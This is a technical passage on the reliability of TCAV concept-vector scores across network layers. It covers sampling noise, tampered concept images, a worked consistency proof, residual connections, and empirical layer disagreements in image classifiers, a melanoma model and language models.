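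Later work has extended the concern to the non-concept images alone. In 2025, Schnoor and colleagues derived the mean and covariance of several types of CAV and concluded that the vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples. Nicolson and colleagues also found that changing these images in tests of a melanoma classifier altered what a vector meant. Forty random sets from one unsuitable collection will give consistent scores, but those scores won't measure sensitivity to the intended concept.

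### Concept pictures altered on purpose

Every run uses the same small set of concept pictures, so anyone who can change that set can influence all the results. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that slight changes to the pictures can alter the results without any change to the network. In separate experiments, they made relevant concepts appear unimportant, such as "scaly" for several kinds of snake, and irrelevant concepts appear important, such as corgis for the class "honeycomb".

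The effect varied with the class, concept and layer, and it carried over moderately to networks other than the one used to prepare the pictures. In most of these tests, Brown and Kvinge measured the average size of the sensitivities, so their figures don't translate directly into TCAV scores. But the changes alter the concept vector, which both measures use.

The shift remained when each measurement was repeated with 70 different random sets, as expected, because changing the random images does not correct the altered concept images. For the same reason, the t-test does not protect against this tampering. Users who collect their own concept images face little risk of deliberate tampering, but those who download a ready-made set should compare its scores with those from a second set they gather independently.

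### Allowing for noise when comparing layers

The noise can differ between layers of the same network, so single runs are a poor way to compare layers. In the BERT-based classifier of film reviews, the curves for logistic regression imply that a score computed with 300 random texts has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at one of the two layers tested and 0.15 at the other. Even if both layers had the same true mean, the difference between one run at each would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging 30 runs at each layer would reduce this to about 0.03, and a gap of 0.18 would then be hard to attribute to chance.

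A fair comparison also uses the same concept pictures and random sets at both layers. The user can then subtract one layer's score from the other's within each run and test whether the average difference is zero. This removes noise that affects both layers alike and keeps a change of pictures from looking like a difference between layers. The concept pictures may still have a quirk that affects only one layer, such as a common background that the earlier layer represents more strongly. To check for that, the user can repeat the comparison with striped pictures from another source. If the scores still differ by a similar amount, the difference probably comes from the layers themselves.

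## Why vectors fitted at different layers are not equivalent

Two layers can give opposite TCAV scores for the same concept and class, even with unlimited pictures and no noise in the vectors. This happens because the user fits the concept vectors separately at each layer. The gradients aren't the cause, since a fixed rule links them across the network's layers.

### How a step at one layer affects the next

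Let layer 1 be any layer of the network and layer 2 any later layer. Let a and b be their activations, and let f be the part of the network between them, so that b = f(a). Let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs for "striped" at layers 1 and 2.

A small step along v₁ changes the activations at layer 2. The change depends on the Jacobian of f, written J_f(a), which is a matrix of local slopes. It has a row for each layer 2 activation and a column for each layer 1 activation, and each entry is the rate at which the first changes as the second rises. Multiplying the matrix by v₁ gives the direction in which layer 2 moves:

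f(a + εv₁) ≈ f(a) + ε J_f(a)v₁

The rest of the network turns this movement into a change in the logit. If g is the gradient of the zebra logit at layer 2, the chain rule gives these concept sensitivities:

S₁ = g · J_f(a)v₁  (layer 1)

S₂ = g · v₂  (layer 2)

Both formulas contain the same gradient, so the sensitivities can differ only because J_f(a)v₁ differs from v₂. If J_f(a)v₁ points in the same direction as v₂ for every zebra photograph, the two sensitivities always have the same sign. The two TCAV scores are then equal even if the vectors differ in length, because TCAV counts only signs.

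The usual method does not enforce this condition. The user fits v₂ to the layer 2 activations without using v₁ or the slopes of f. The two vectors are related because they come from the same pictures, but this does not make them equivalent.

When the vectors are differences of means, we can work out how v₁ and v₂ are related. Suppose the concept and comparison examples come in pairs whose activations differ by exactly v₁ at layer 1. Then v₂ is the average of f(a + v₁) − f(a) over the comparison examples, where a is the example's activation at layer 1. Each of these differences is the average of J_f v₁ along the straight line from a to a + v₁. So v₂ depends on the slopes of f around the probe dataset, while the sensitivity at layer 1 depends on the slopes at the zebra photographs. If f responds differently to stripes on fabric and stripes on zebras, the sensitivities at the two layers can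 disagree.

### A worked example

Take a network with two activations at each layer. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

b₁ = ReLU(a₁)

b₂ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5)

logit = b₁ − 3b₂

At layer 1, all the concept examples have activations (1, 0) and all the comparison examples have (0, 0). At layer 2, the second activation is zero for both groups because a₁ + a₂ never reaches 1.5, so each example has the same activations as at layer 1. The difference of means is therefore (1, 0) at both layers, and a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly at either layer.

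Now take three inputs from the class:

| Class input (a₁, a₂) | b₂ | J_f(a)v₁ | Sensitivity at layer 1 | Sensitivity at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.4 | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The TCAV score is 1/3 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2. With a null score of 0.5, a user would conclude from layer 1 that the concept is evidence against the class, and from layer 2 that it is evidence for the class.

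The disagreement comes from b₂, which is zero for every picture in the probe dataset, so v₂, the vector fitted at layer 2, has a zero entry for it. But b₂ is active for the first two class inputs, where raising a₁ also raises b₂, and each unit of b₂ lowers the logit by 3. A step along v₁ includes this decrease, while a step along v₂ misses it because it raises b₁ and leaves b₂ unchanged.

Removing the concept shows that the layer 1 score is the better answer here. Setting a₁ to 0 raises the logit from −0.5 to 0 for the first input and from −0.2 to 0 for the second, and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the third. The concept therefore counts against the class for two of the three inputs, as the layer 1 score indicates. Subtracting v₂ from the first input's layer 2 activations gives (0, 0.5) and lowers the logit to −1.5. But this leaves one of the concept's effects in place, because b₂ would be 0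 without the concept.

A step along the concept vector at an early layer includes more of the effects on later layers, but it is useful only if the vector represents the concept well at that early layer. Classifiers often separate complex concepts less accurately in early layers, so earlier layers are not always more reliable.

Better-matched examples can reduce the disagreement between layers. Suppose the concept examples lie at (1, 1) and the comparison examples at (0, 1), closer to the first two class inputs. The difference of means at layer 1 is still (1, 0), but at layer 2 it becomes (1, 0.5), because b₂ is now active for the concept examples. The sensitivity at layer 2 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for every input, so the score is 0. The layer 1 score is still 1/3, so both scores are now below 0.5. The layer 2 score can't equal 1/3 in this network, because only linear operations follow layer 2,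 which makes the sensitivity the same for every input and the score either 0 or 1.

Another option is to calculate the second vector from the first. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a tool for language models that averages the Jacobian over many inputs and uses the average to map activations from one layer to a later one. In the example, the average Jacobian for the three class inputs turns v₁ into (1, 2/3), which gives a sensitivity of −1 at layer 2, the mean of −2, −2 and 1. But the average Jacobian doesn't preserve differences between inputs, so every input now has the same sensitivity and the score is 0 instead of 1/3.

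### The definition of layer consistency

Nicolson and colleagues define a stricter kind of agreement, which they call layer consistency. Two concept vectors are layer consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Adding v₁ at layer 1 then produces the same layer 2 activations as adding v₂ at layer 2, so the network's output is also the same.

In the worked example, the equation holds at (0, 0), where both sides equal (1, 0). At (1, 1) it fails, because the left side is (2, 1.5) and the right side is (2, 0.5).

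Nicolson and colleagues then work out which functions f allow a consistent pair of vectors. They start by rearranging the definition:

v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a)

The left side is one fixed vector, so the right side can't depend on a. Its derivative with respect to a must therefore be zero, which means that

J_f(a + v₁) = J_f(a)

The slopes of f repeat whenever the activations move by v₁. Nicolson and colleagues split these slopes into an average M over one period and a remainder that averages zero. Integrating M gives a linear function, Ma. Integrating the remainder gives a function p that returns to the same value after each step of v₁, because its rises and falls cancel over a full period. The result is

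f(a) = Ma + p(a) + c, where p(a + v₁) = p(a)

Substituting this into the definition gives v₂ = Mv₁. A CAV has a non-zero length, so Mv₁ must be non-zero. This requires M to be non-zero, but that is not sufficient, because a non-zero matrix can still map some vectors to zero.

Nicolson and colleagues think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period equals a CAV. That is reasonable for functions that rise and fall like a wave, but a function that stays constant along v₁ also counts as periodic, even if it is nonlinear in other directions. For example, f(a) = a₁ + ReLU(a₂) gives a consistent pair for v₁ = (1, 0), because ReLU(a₂) stays constant along v₁ and each step of v₁ adds 1. The condition therefore restricts how f changes along v₁ but doesn't require f as a whole to be linear or wave-like.

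### Linear, ReLU and sigmoid layers

If f is linear, Mv₁ is always a consistent vector. The difference of means gives this vector, because multiplying all the activations by M also multiplies the difference between their means by M.

A classifier may not find it. In the earlier brightness example, where brightness changed both activations equally, the classifier's vector was (1, −1). Suppose the next layer does nothing except double the first activation. Half of the new first activation minus the second now isolates the stripes, so the classifier's vector points along (0.5, −1). The consistent vector is (2, −1). If the gradient at layer 2 is (1, 1), the sensitivities are

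layer 1: (1, 1) · (2, −1) = 1

layer 2: (1, 1) · (0.5, −1) = −0.5

If every class input has this gradient, the TCAV score is 1 at layer 1 and 0 at layer 2, although the network has only doubled a number. The difference of means gives (1, 0) at layer 1 and (2, 0) at layer 2, and the sensitivity is 2 at both layers. This is another reason to prefer the difference of means when comparing layers.

With ReLU, the effect of a step depends on where it starts. Let a be a single activation before the ReLU, and u the amount that v₁ adds to it:

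| Activation before the step | Activation after the step | Change in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | u | 2 to 3: change of 1 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | a + u | −0.4 to 0.6: change of 0.6 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | −a | 0.4 to −0.6: change of −0.4 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | −3 to −2: no change |

For a pair to be consistent, the matching entry of v₂ must equal the change for every input. This is possible if the activation stays positive for all inputs or never becomes positive for any, but not if this differs between inputs. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that no consistent pair exists across a ReLU if the activations can take any value.

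Their general proof assumes that f is differentiable everywhere, which ReLU is not at zero, but the result holds without that assumption. For a consistent pair, let M be any matrix with Mv₁ = v₂. Adding v₁ to a adds v₂ to both f(a) and Ma, so f(a) − Ma doesn't change, which is what "periodic" means here.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), is more restrictive still, because no non-zero step has a constant effect. Nicolson and colleagues show this algebraically, but it also follows from the function's range. Every output lies between 0 and 1, and repeating a step with a constant effect would eventually push the output outside that range. The curve flattens at both ends, so a step of 1 raises the output by 0.23 if it starts at 0 but by only 0.03 if it starts at 3.

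### How much the proof establishes

The proof rules out exact equality in most networks, but this is a weaker conclusion than it may seem.

First, it covers inputs that may never occur. TCAV uses only the activations of one class, and the activations of real pictures fill only a small part of the space. Some ReLUs may be active for every zebra photograph and others for none. If f is linear over the region containing the zebra activations and the small steps from them, a consistent pair can exist for zebras even though none exists in general.

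The definition also uses a fixed step size, whereas TCAV uses an infinitely small step. At the class input (1, 0.2), a full step along v₁ activates b₂. The left side of the definition is then (2, 0.7) and the right side is (2, 0), so the vectors don't meet the definition even though both layers give that input a sensitivity of 1. With a step a tenth as long, both sides are (1.1, 0). At (1, 1), the shorter step still gives different results, (1.1, 0.6) and (1.1, 0.5), and a mismatch that remains at small steps is the kind that affects TCAV. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues typically scale each step to 1% of the average length of the layer's activations, which is much closer to TCAV's infinitely small step.

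A network built from linear operations and ReLUs is exactly linear within each region of activation space where the same ReLUs are active. The Jacobian is constant inside such a region, so J_f v₁ is the layer 2 vector that corresponds to v₁ for any step that stays within the region. The photographs of a class, however, lie in many regions. One vector at layer 2 can correspond to v₁ for almost all the photographs if the Jacobian varies little between regions, but not if it varies a lot, as it does between the two regions in the worked example.

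Even a clear mismatch between the vectors doesn't have to change the scores. If the logit in the worked example were b₁ − 0.5b₂, the sensitivities at layer 1 would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and those at layer 2 would still all be 1. Both layers would score 1, with the same vectors and the same inconsistency as before. The difference between the sensitivities is

S₁ − S₂ = g · (J_f(a)v₁ − v₂)

The signs can be opposite only if this difference is larger in size than S₂. Sensitivities near zero are therefore the most likely to change sign between layers, as they are between random sets.

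Conversely, layer consistency over a fixed step doesn't guarantee equal scores. For example, if f(a) = a + 0.5 sin(2πa) for a single activation a, a step of 1 always raises f by exactly 1, so the vectors are perfectly consistent. But at a = 0.5 the slope of f is 1 − π, or about −2.1, so a tiny increase in a lowers f even though a full step raises it. No ordinary layer looks like this, but the example shows that TCAV depends on the chain-rule condition, which applies to tiny steps.

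The proof therefore explains why users shouldn't expect vectors at different layers to be interchangeable, but not how often their scores will conflict. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the vectors represent different components of the same concept. Kim and colleagues had generated images from the CAV for "knitted", and Nicolson and colleagues did the same for "car" at successive layers of a ResNet-50. The early layers produced square, box-like shapes, and later ones produced recognisable sections of cars. The images are only suggestive evidence, but if the vectors do represent different components, a class could respond positively to boxes and negatively to cars.

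### What residual connections preserve

ResNet-50 and most language models have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If F is the calculation inside the block, then

f(a) = a + F(a)

*Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the Jacobian of such a block as the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. A step along v₁ therefore reaches layer 2 as

J_f(a)v₁ = v₁ + J_F(a)v₁

A residual block passes the original direction on unchanged and adds its own response to it. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived the same pattern for any number of blocks. The activations at a deep layer equal those at a shallow layer plus the outputs of all the blocks between them, and the gradient is the sum of a part that flows directly back to the shallow layer and a part that passes through the blocks.

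This matches the form in the consistency proof, with the identity as the linear part and F as the periodic part. If F doesn't change along v₁, then v₁ is its own consistent partner at layer 2. A network could carry "striped" unchanged through many blocks this way, provided F in each block didn't change along that direction.

Residual connections don't prevent disagreement between layers if the block responds to a step along the concept vector. The worked example becomes a residual block if b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = a₂ + ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5), and both fitted vectors and all six sensitivities stay the same. The residual connection carries the step along v₁ forward, but for two of the class inputs the block's response outweighs it.

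In image networks, the preservation is also less complete than the formula suggests. The equations for many blocks are exact only if nothing follows the addition, but the original ResNets apply a ReLU after it. A few blocks shrink the grid and increase the number of feature maps, so they replace the identity with another layer of weights. Across such a block, v₁ and v₂ have different numbers of entries.

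Longon (2024) examined seven blocks of a smaller relative of ResNet-50 in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. For each feature map, he generated one image that strongly activated the input to the addition and another that strongly activated the block's own contribution, then compared the output's response to each. Some feature maps mostly passed on their input, some mostly replaced it, and others mixed the two. In the blocks that shrink the grid, most feature maps replaced their input, and in the last block all of them fell into the category closest to replacement. A concept vector is therefore likely to change most in these blocks, though Longon studied single feature maps in one network and didn't fit CAVs.

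Some of the mixing has a recognisable purpose. In one feature map, the input responded to small black dots and the block's output responded to large ones, so their sum responded to both. A vector for "dotted" fitted before that block could therefore represent a narrower range of dots than one fitted after it.

Transformer language models have the same number of activations at each layer, so vectors from different layers are easier to compare. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the activations at neighbouring layers were relatively similar, and more so in larger models. But one concept accounts for only a small part of the activations, so its direction can change a lot even when the activations as a whole change little.

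Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how much concept vectors change between layers, using 17 concepts and 29 language models. He fitted a difference-of-means vector at every layer, then compared the vectors at the start and end of the main stretch of layers in which each model developed the concept. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Henry estimates that noise alone would give a similarity of 0.970, so estimation error can't explain the change. His work is a single-author preprint, and he withdrew several claims from its first version. He also ignored the sign of each cosine, so a vector that reversed completely would have counted as unchanged, even though a reversal would matter most to TCAV.

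v₁ and v₂ can be consistent even if the angle between them is large, because the network might turn the concept's direction as it processes the activations. J_f v₁ would then turn too and could still match v₂. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) provides weak evidence of this. Most of its vectors changed direction across layers, but the relationships between different vectors at the same layer persisted from layer to layer, as they would if the network turned the vectors together. To test consistency, researchers have to compare v₂ with J_f v₁, not with v₁.

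A more direct test of what the residual connections preserve is to fit a vector at one layer and add it at another. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) took vectors fitted at layer 13 of a language model, for behaviours such as refusing requests, and added them at other layers. They still changed the model's behaviour, and worked better at some earlier layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The drop suggests that much of the effect comes from later blocks responding to the vector, because a vector added after those blocks cannot affect them. If the residual connections only carried the vector to the output, the choice of layer would make little difference.

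Vectors can also have similar effects without being equivalent. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained a separate vector at each layer of a language model to improve its reasoning, and the vectors gave similar gains. They concluded that the vectors relied on different mechanisms, because their comparisons didn't support the explanation that each early vector turned into the later layer's own vector as it passed through the network. The result doesn't transfer directly to CAVs, since these vectors were trained on a task rather than on examples of a concept, but two layers may still have the same TCAV score for different reasons.

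## How much scores disagree between layers in practice

In the image networks that researchers have tested, TCAV scores from different layers usually agree in direction. A sizeable minority conflict, sometimes between neighbouring layers where classifiers detect the concept almost perfectly.

### The consistency error for "striped"

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far two vectors for one concept are from being interchangeable. They took a CAV for "striped" at a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, added it to the activations, and compared the result at the next layer with the result of adding a second vector there. The consistency error is the distance between the two results:

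error = ‖f(a + v₁) − (f(a) + v₂)‖

The first vector, v₁, was always an ordinary CAV. They obtained the second vector, v₂, in several ways:

| Second vector | How they obtained it | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Adjusted a "striped" CAV step by step to make the error as small as possible | Lowest, but above zero |
| Ordinary | Fitted a "striped" CAV as usual, with a different random set | Higher than optimised |
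| Random | Fitted a CAV to random images on both sides | Higher than ordinary |
| Projected | Passed v₁ itself through f, as if it were a picture's activations | Above zero |

Ordinary CAVs have lower error than random ones, so vectors fitted separately at two layers have something in common, but random vectors are a weak baseline. If both steps move the activations a distance s and the cosine between them is c, the error is s√(2 − 2c). A perpendicular vector gives an error of 1.41s, while adding no vector gives an error of s. A second vector with a cosine between 0 and 0.5 can therefore have lower error than a random one but higher error than no vector.

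Optimised vectors have a lower error than ordinary ones, so the usual fitting method misses the best available match. Some error remains after optimisation because no single vector can match the effect of v₁ on every picture.

Both effects occur in the small network with two activations per layer. For its three class inputs, a full step along v₁ changes layer 2 by (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.7). The fitted vector is (1, 0), so the errors are 1, 1 and 0.7, which average 0.9. The vector with the lowest average error is (1, 1). Its errors are 0, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.1, so better fitting could remove most of the error but not all.

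Nicolson and colleagues ran the optimisation from several starting points and got nearly identical errors, which suggests they found the true minimum. They also varied the length of the second vector from zero to twice its usual value. The best length reduced the error only slightly, so the mismatch is mainly in direction.

The projected vector is a less useful benchmark because passing v₁ through f treats v₁ as a picture, and the network's slopes at that point may be quite unlike its slopes at a real picture. The projected vector's error confirms that the layers don't preserve addition, but the Jacobian gives a better estimate of what a step along v₁ becomes.

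The consistency error can't show how often TCAV scores conflict, since a mismatch between vectors need not change the sign of any sensitivity.

### Contradictory scores

The simplest explanation for a conflict between layers is a poor classifier. Nicolson and colleagues found that classifier accuracy on held-out images tended to rise towards the output, though not equally for every concept. On Elements, their dataset of drawn shapes, classifiers detected colours easily at every layer but did worse on shapes and textures at the second layer. The researchers therefore excluded that layer and focused on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy.

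For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" scored above the null score at the fourth of the network's six convolutional layers and below it at the fifth. Shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so a user who checked accuracy would have trusted both conflicting results.

With Elements, we can tell which layer's score is wrong. An object can't be both a cross and a square, so increasing "cross" should lower the logit for this class or leave it unchanged. The fifth layer's score is consistent with this, but the fourth's isn't. One guess is that the fourth layer represents a cross partly through straight edges and corners, which squares also have. For most networks, users don't know the right answer in advance, so they would only see two results that look reliable but disagree.

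In the ResNet-50, the concept "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at the second-to-last block, but scores at earlier layers did not indicate that either class was sensitive to it. The classifiers were more than 96% accurate at all the layers tested.

The late layer's stripes vector gives a positive score for "leopard", though leopards have spots. This suggests that the vector represents something besides stripes, perhaps patterned fur, so the layer's score for "tiger" may not reflect stripes alone. The layer's position may also affect the score, because each CAV's score can approach 0 or 1 this close to the output. A sudden jump there doesn't have to mean that the network has just begun to use stripes.

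Nicolson and colleagues give further examples from the classes "car wheel", "dock", "sidewalk" and "lionfish", each with at least one concept whose scores conflict. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are.

### How often the direction changes

To measure that, they introduced the layer consistency score. It starts from the share of layers at which a concept scores above the null score for a class:

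layer consistency score = |2 × (share of layers above the null score) − 1|

Suppose a user tests four layers. If all four scores are above the null score, or all four are below it, the result is 1. If three are above and one is below, the share is 0.75 and the result is 0.5. An even split gives 0.

They calculated this for every concept and class in the simple version of Elements. For ImageNet, they used 16 concepts, 6 classes and 8 successive blocks near the end of the ResNet-50.

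| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

These results are much better than chance. If a coin toss decided the direction at each of eight layers, the mean score would be 0.27 and 27% of pairs would score 0. The share of layers with the minority direction is (1 − score)/2, so a user who picked one layer at random would get the minority direction about 8% of the time on Elements and 7% on ImageNet.

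The average is less reassuring for someone who cares about a single concept. In roughly one in seven ImageNet pairs and almost one in four Elements pairs, at least a quarter of the layers have scores in the opposite direction from the rest. The ImageNet figure covers only the network's later layers.

The layer consistency score ignores how far scores are from the null score, so 0.51 and 0.99 count as full agreement if the null score is 0.5. It may also miss disagreement in cases like "striped" for "tiger", where one layer shows an effect and the others show none. This is unclear because Nicolson and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well the *significant* scores agree, but their formula includes every layer.

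Their counts suggest that they dropped the insignificant scores. Seven of the 96 ImageNet pairs scored below 0.2, but only about two scored 0. The rest could not have scored that low with all eight layers included, because the lowest possible value above 0 would be 0.25. Dropping one layer allows a four-to-three split, which gives 0.14. If they did drop insignificant scores, a concept that is significant at only one layer automatically gets a perfect score of 1, so the reported means understate how often a user would reach different conclusions at different layers.

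### How large the differences are

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, measured the spread of the scores themselves. They proposed a new method for making layers agree, but they also ran ordinary TCAV on three ImageNet classifiers, with 50 pictures per concept and ten random sets of 50. These are some of the ordinary scores, averaged over layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets:

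| Concept and class | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, zebra | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.601 (0.145) |
| Zigzagged, zebra | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.618 (0.095) |
| Dotted, zebra | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.484 (0.130) |
| Cobwebbed, spider web | 0.808 (0.140) | 0.644 (0.127) | 0.619 (0.169) |
| Honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.836 (0.132) | 0.648 (0.135) | 0.572 (0.106) |

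In GoogLeNet, a layer one standard deviation below the mean score for "dotted" would score 0.25, and a layer one standard deviation above it would score 0.68. A user who saw only the lower score could conclude that dots make the network less likely to predict "zebra", and a user who saw only the higher score could conclude the opposite.

Across the nine combinations of concept and class, the standard deviation between layers averages 0.17 in GoogLeNet, 0.10 in ResNet50V2 and 0.11 in MobileNetV2. Unlike GoogLeNet, the two networks with smaller spreads have residual connections, which fits the idea that such connections help preserve a concept's direction. But three networks are little evidence, and ResNet50V2's averages also tend to be closer to 0.5, where weak scores at every layer leave less room for the layers to differ.

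Differences between random sets could hardly explain the largest spreads. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the mean of ten independent scores can't have one above 0.16. If He and colleagues averaged their ten runs at each layer, five of the nine GoogLeNet spreads are larger than even this much noise would be expected to produce. The spread also remained in a further test with more pictures, 500 per concept, with standard deviations of 0.18 for "car" on the class "cab" and 0.13 for "bird" on "robin".

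In GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer, all the texture concepts, including "dotted", scored high for "zebra". The choice of comparison images may explain this. Texture pictures are often close-ups of a repeated pattern, while the random images are ordinary photographs. All the concept vectors could therefore share a component for "repeated pattern", which alone would raise the zebra logit. A relative CAV, which would compare each texture with the others, would remove much of this shared component.

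He and colleagues also report a range ratio, which they define as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest. Scores between 0 and 1 can't give a ratio above 1 under this definition, but four of the printed ratios for ordinary TCAV are above 1, including 1.576 for "dotted" in GoogLeNet. Dividing by the mean instead would allow these values, and would make the gap between the highest and lowest "dotted" scores 0.73. The paper doesn't say that the ratios were calculated this way, so the standard deviations are safer to use.

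*E-TCAV* compares each layer with the penultimate layer, across four network designs and five datasets. Its agreement score asks whether two layers fall on the same side of a threshold, then averages the answer over every threshold from 0 to 1. The calculation simplifies to

agreement = 1 − |score at one layer − score at the other|

averaged over concepts. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one, and it fell further back.

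An agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average. Two sets of unrelated scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have an average agreement of 0.67. If an earlier layer's scores were always 0.5 and the penultimate layer's were always 0 or 1, their agreement would be 0.5. Layers near the output agree better than in either of these cases, but with an agreement of 0.75, many individual scores could still conflict.

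### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues illustrated these problems with a realistic medical example. An earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis had used CAVs at a single layer, but its data were not public, so they built a similar case. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Given a pair of photographs, one with melanoma and one without, the model ranked the one with melanoma higher 91% of the time.

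They wanted to know whether the network used the signs doctors use or took shortcuts. For the medical concepts, they used a public dataset in which experts had labelled features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They labelled three possible confounders themselves: dark corners, dark borders and the presence of a ruler. For each concept they used 70 pictures and fitted 30 CAVs.

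The medical vectors were poor. Their classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it was pictures in which the experts had marked the feature as absent. The classifiers for confounders reached 80–90%, perhaps because a ruler or a black corner is simpler to detect.

The new comparison set caused a different problem, because it often made vectors with opposite meanings the most similar pairs. Nicolson and colleagues had expected these vectors to point in clearly different directions. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images.

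They attribute this to the comparison set that the two concepts share. That makes sense, because pictures of regular and irregular vessels both show vessels, which the comparison pictures lack. Both vectors may largely represent the presence of vessels, and neither isolates regularity, the property a doctor would want to know about.

The TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing. Many medical concepts had consistent scores across layers with either comparison set. The irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the confounders' scores were often not significant. Someone who saw only these scores could conclude that the network relies on the same features as a dermatologist.

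Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of medical vectors could support a meaningful score. Their case shows why agreement between layers isn't proof that a score is right. Every layer's vector comes from the same 70 pictures, so a peculiarity of those pictures can carry through the network and give the same wrong answer at each layer.

The confounders had better vectors, but for dark corners and dark borders, accuracy fell at later layers, contrary to the usual trend. These concepts depend on position, which the vectors distinguished less clearly later in the network. The best layer for a medical concept may therefore be a poor one for a concept at the edge of the picture.

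The spatial norms of the "dark borders" vector were also concentrated at the top of the picture. To correct this bias, Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example pictures horizontally and vertically and refitted the vectors. The norms changed little, but accuracy improved for each confounder and the scores became significant at more layers.

Even then, the scores for "ruler" disagreed between two layers. At layer 3.4, in the third group of blocks, the score was above the null score, which suggests that a ruler makes the network more likely to predict melanoma. At layer 4.2, the last block, it was below the null score, which suggests the opposite. The classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, too little to justify preferring one layer. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers, and found only weak evidence that the network was sensitive to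 dark corners.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks because layer 4.2 is the last convolutional layer. The paper excludes that layer from its ImageNet tests because each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1 there. The two means can still point in opposite directions, but their sizes aren't comparable, and a significant result at the last layer is weak evidence. A comparison with layer 4.1 would have been fairer.

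### Transformers and language models

Researchers know less about TCAV scores in transformers. Wenkmann and Garreau included several in their experiments, usually at two layers each, but they didn't measure whether the two layers agreed. *E-TCAV* compares layers on a text task, detecting toxic comments, with concepts such as "insult" and "obscene". But its overall agreement figure averages text with images, so it can't show whether text models behave differently.

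Most of the recent evidence concerns the vectors. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared each vector with its counterparts at other layers in four language models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.5 (a 60-degree angle) at two layers apart and close to the value for random vectors at eight layers apart. The "risk persona" vectors were an exception, staying at 0.4–0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. How quickly a direction changes therefore depends on the concept and on how researchers construct its vector.

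Henry found large changes between layers much closer together in his 29 language models. Within the layers where a concept developed, the largest change from one layer to the next averaged 0.38, which means a cosine of 0.62, or an angle of about 52 degrees. The vectors were steadier after those layers. Where he could compare the final direction with the one at the next layer, the average cosine was 0.83.

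These vectors changed a lot, but they were not arbitrary. When Henry removed a concept's direction from the activations, the separation between texts with and without the concept fell by an average of 66%. Removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In 69% of cases, a vector taken after the main change worked better than one from the layer with the clearest separation. But it beat vectors from other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, no better than chance, so the advantage came from going later in the network rather than from finding a particular layer.

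Neither of these studies computes TCAV scores, and a large change in direction doesn't necessarily change a score. Whether the relations between concepts change from layer to layer matters more. *Representations in Motion* (2026) offers a way to test this by measuring the cosine between two difference-of-means directions at each layer and recording the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second. A large drop would mean that two directions nearly coincide in an early layer but are distinct in a later one. Entanglement between the two concepts would then depend on the layer, and TCAV scores could too.

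*From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in three language models and found that the middle layers were the most useful for detecting and steering concepts. This supports choosing a middle layer to find a good vector, but it doesn't show that TCAV scores are correct there.

### Weighing the causes

Random sampling can explain a conflict between two single runs, but it explains the best-documented conflicts poorly. Nicolson and colleagues averaged 30 CAVs and tested the results against random vectors. Several of the spreads in GoogLeNet are too large to be sampling noise, and Henry found changes in direction far larger than his estimate of the noise.

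A user should discard vectors from weak classifiers in early layers. These classifiers may explain much of the disagreement in studies that test every layer without checking accuracy. They can't explain the disagreement for "cross", "striped" or "ruler", where the classifiers did well, or almost equally well, at the layers with conflicting scores.

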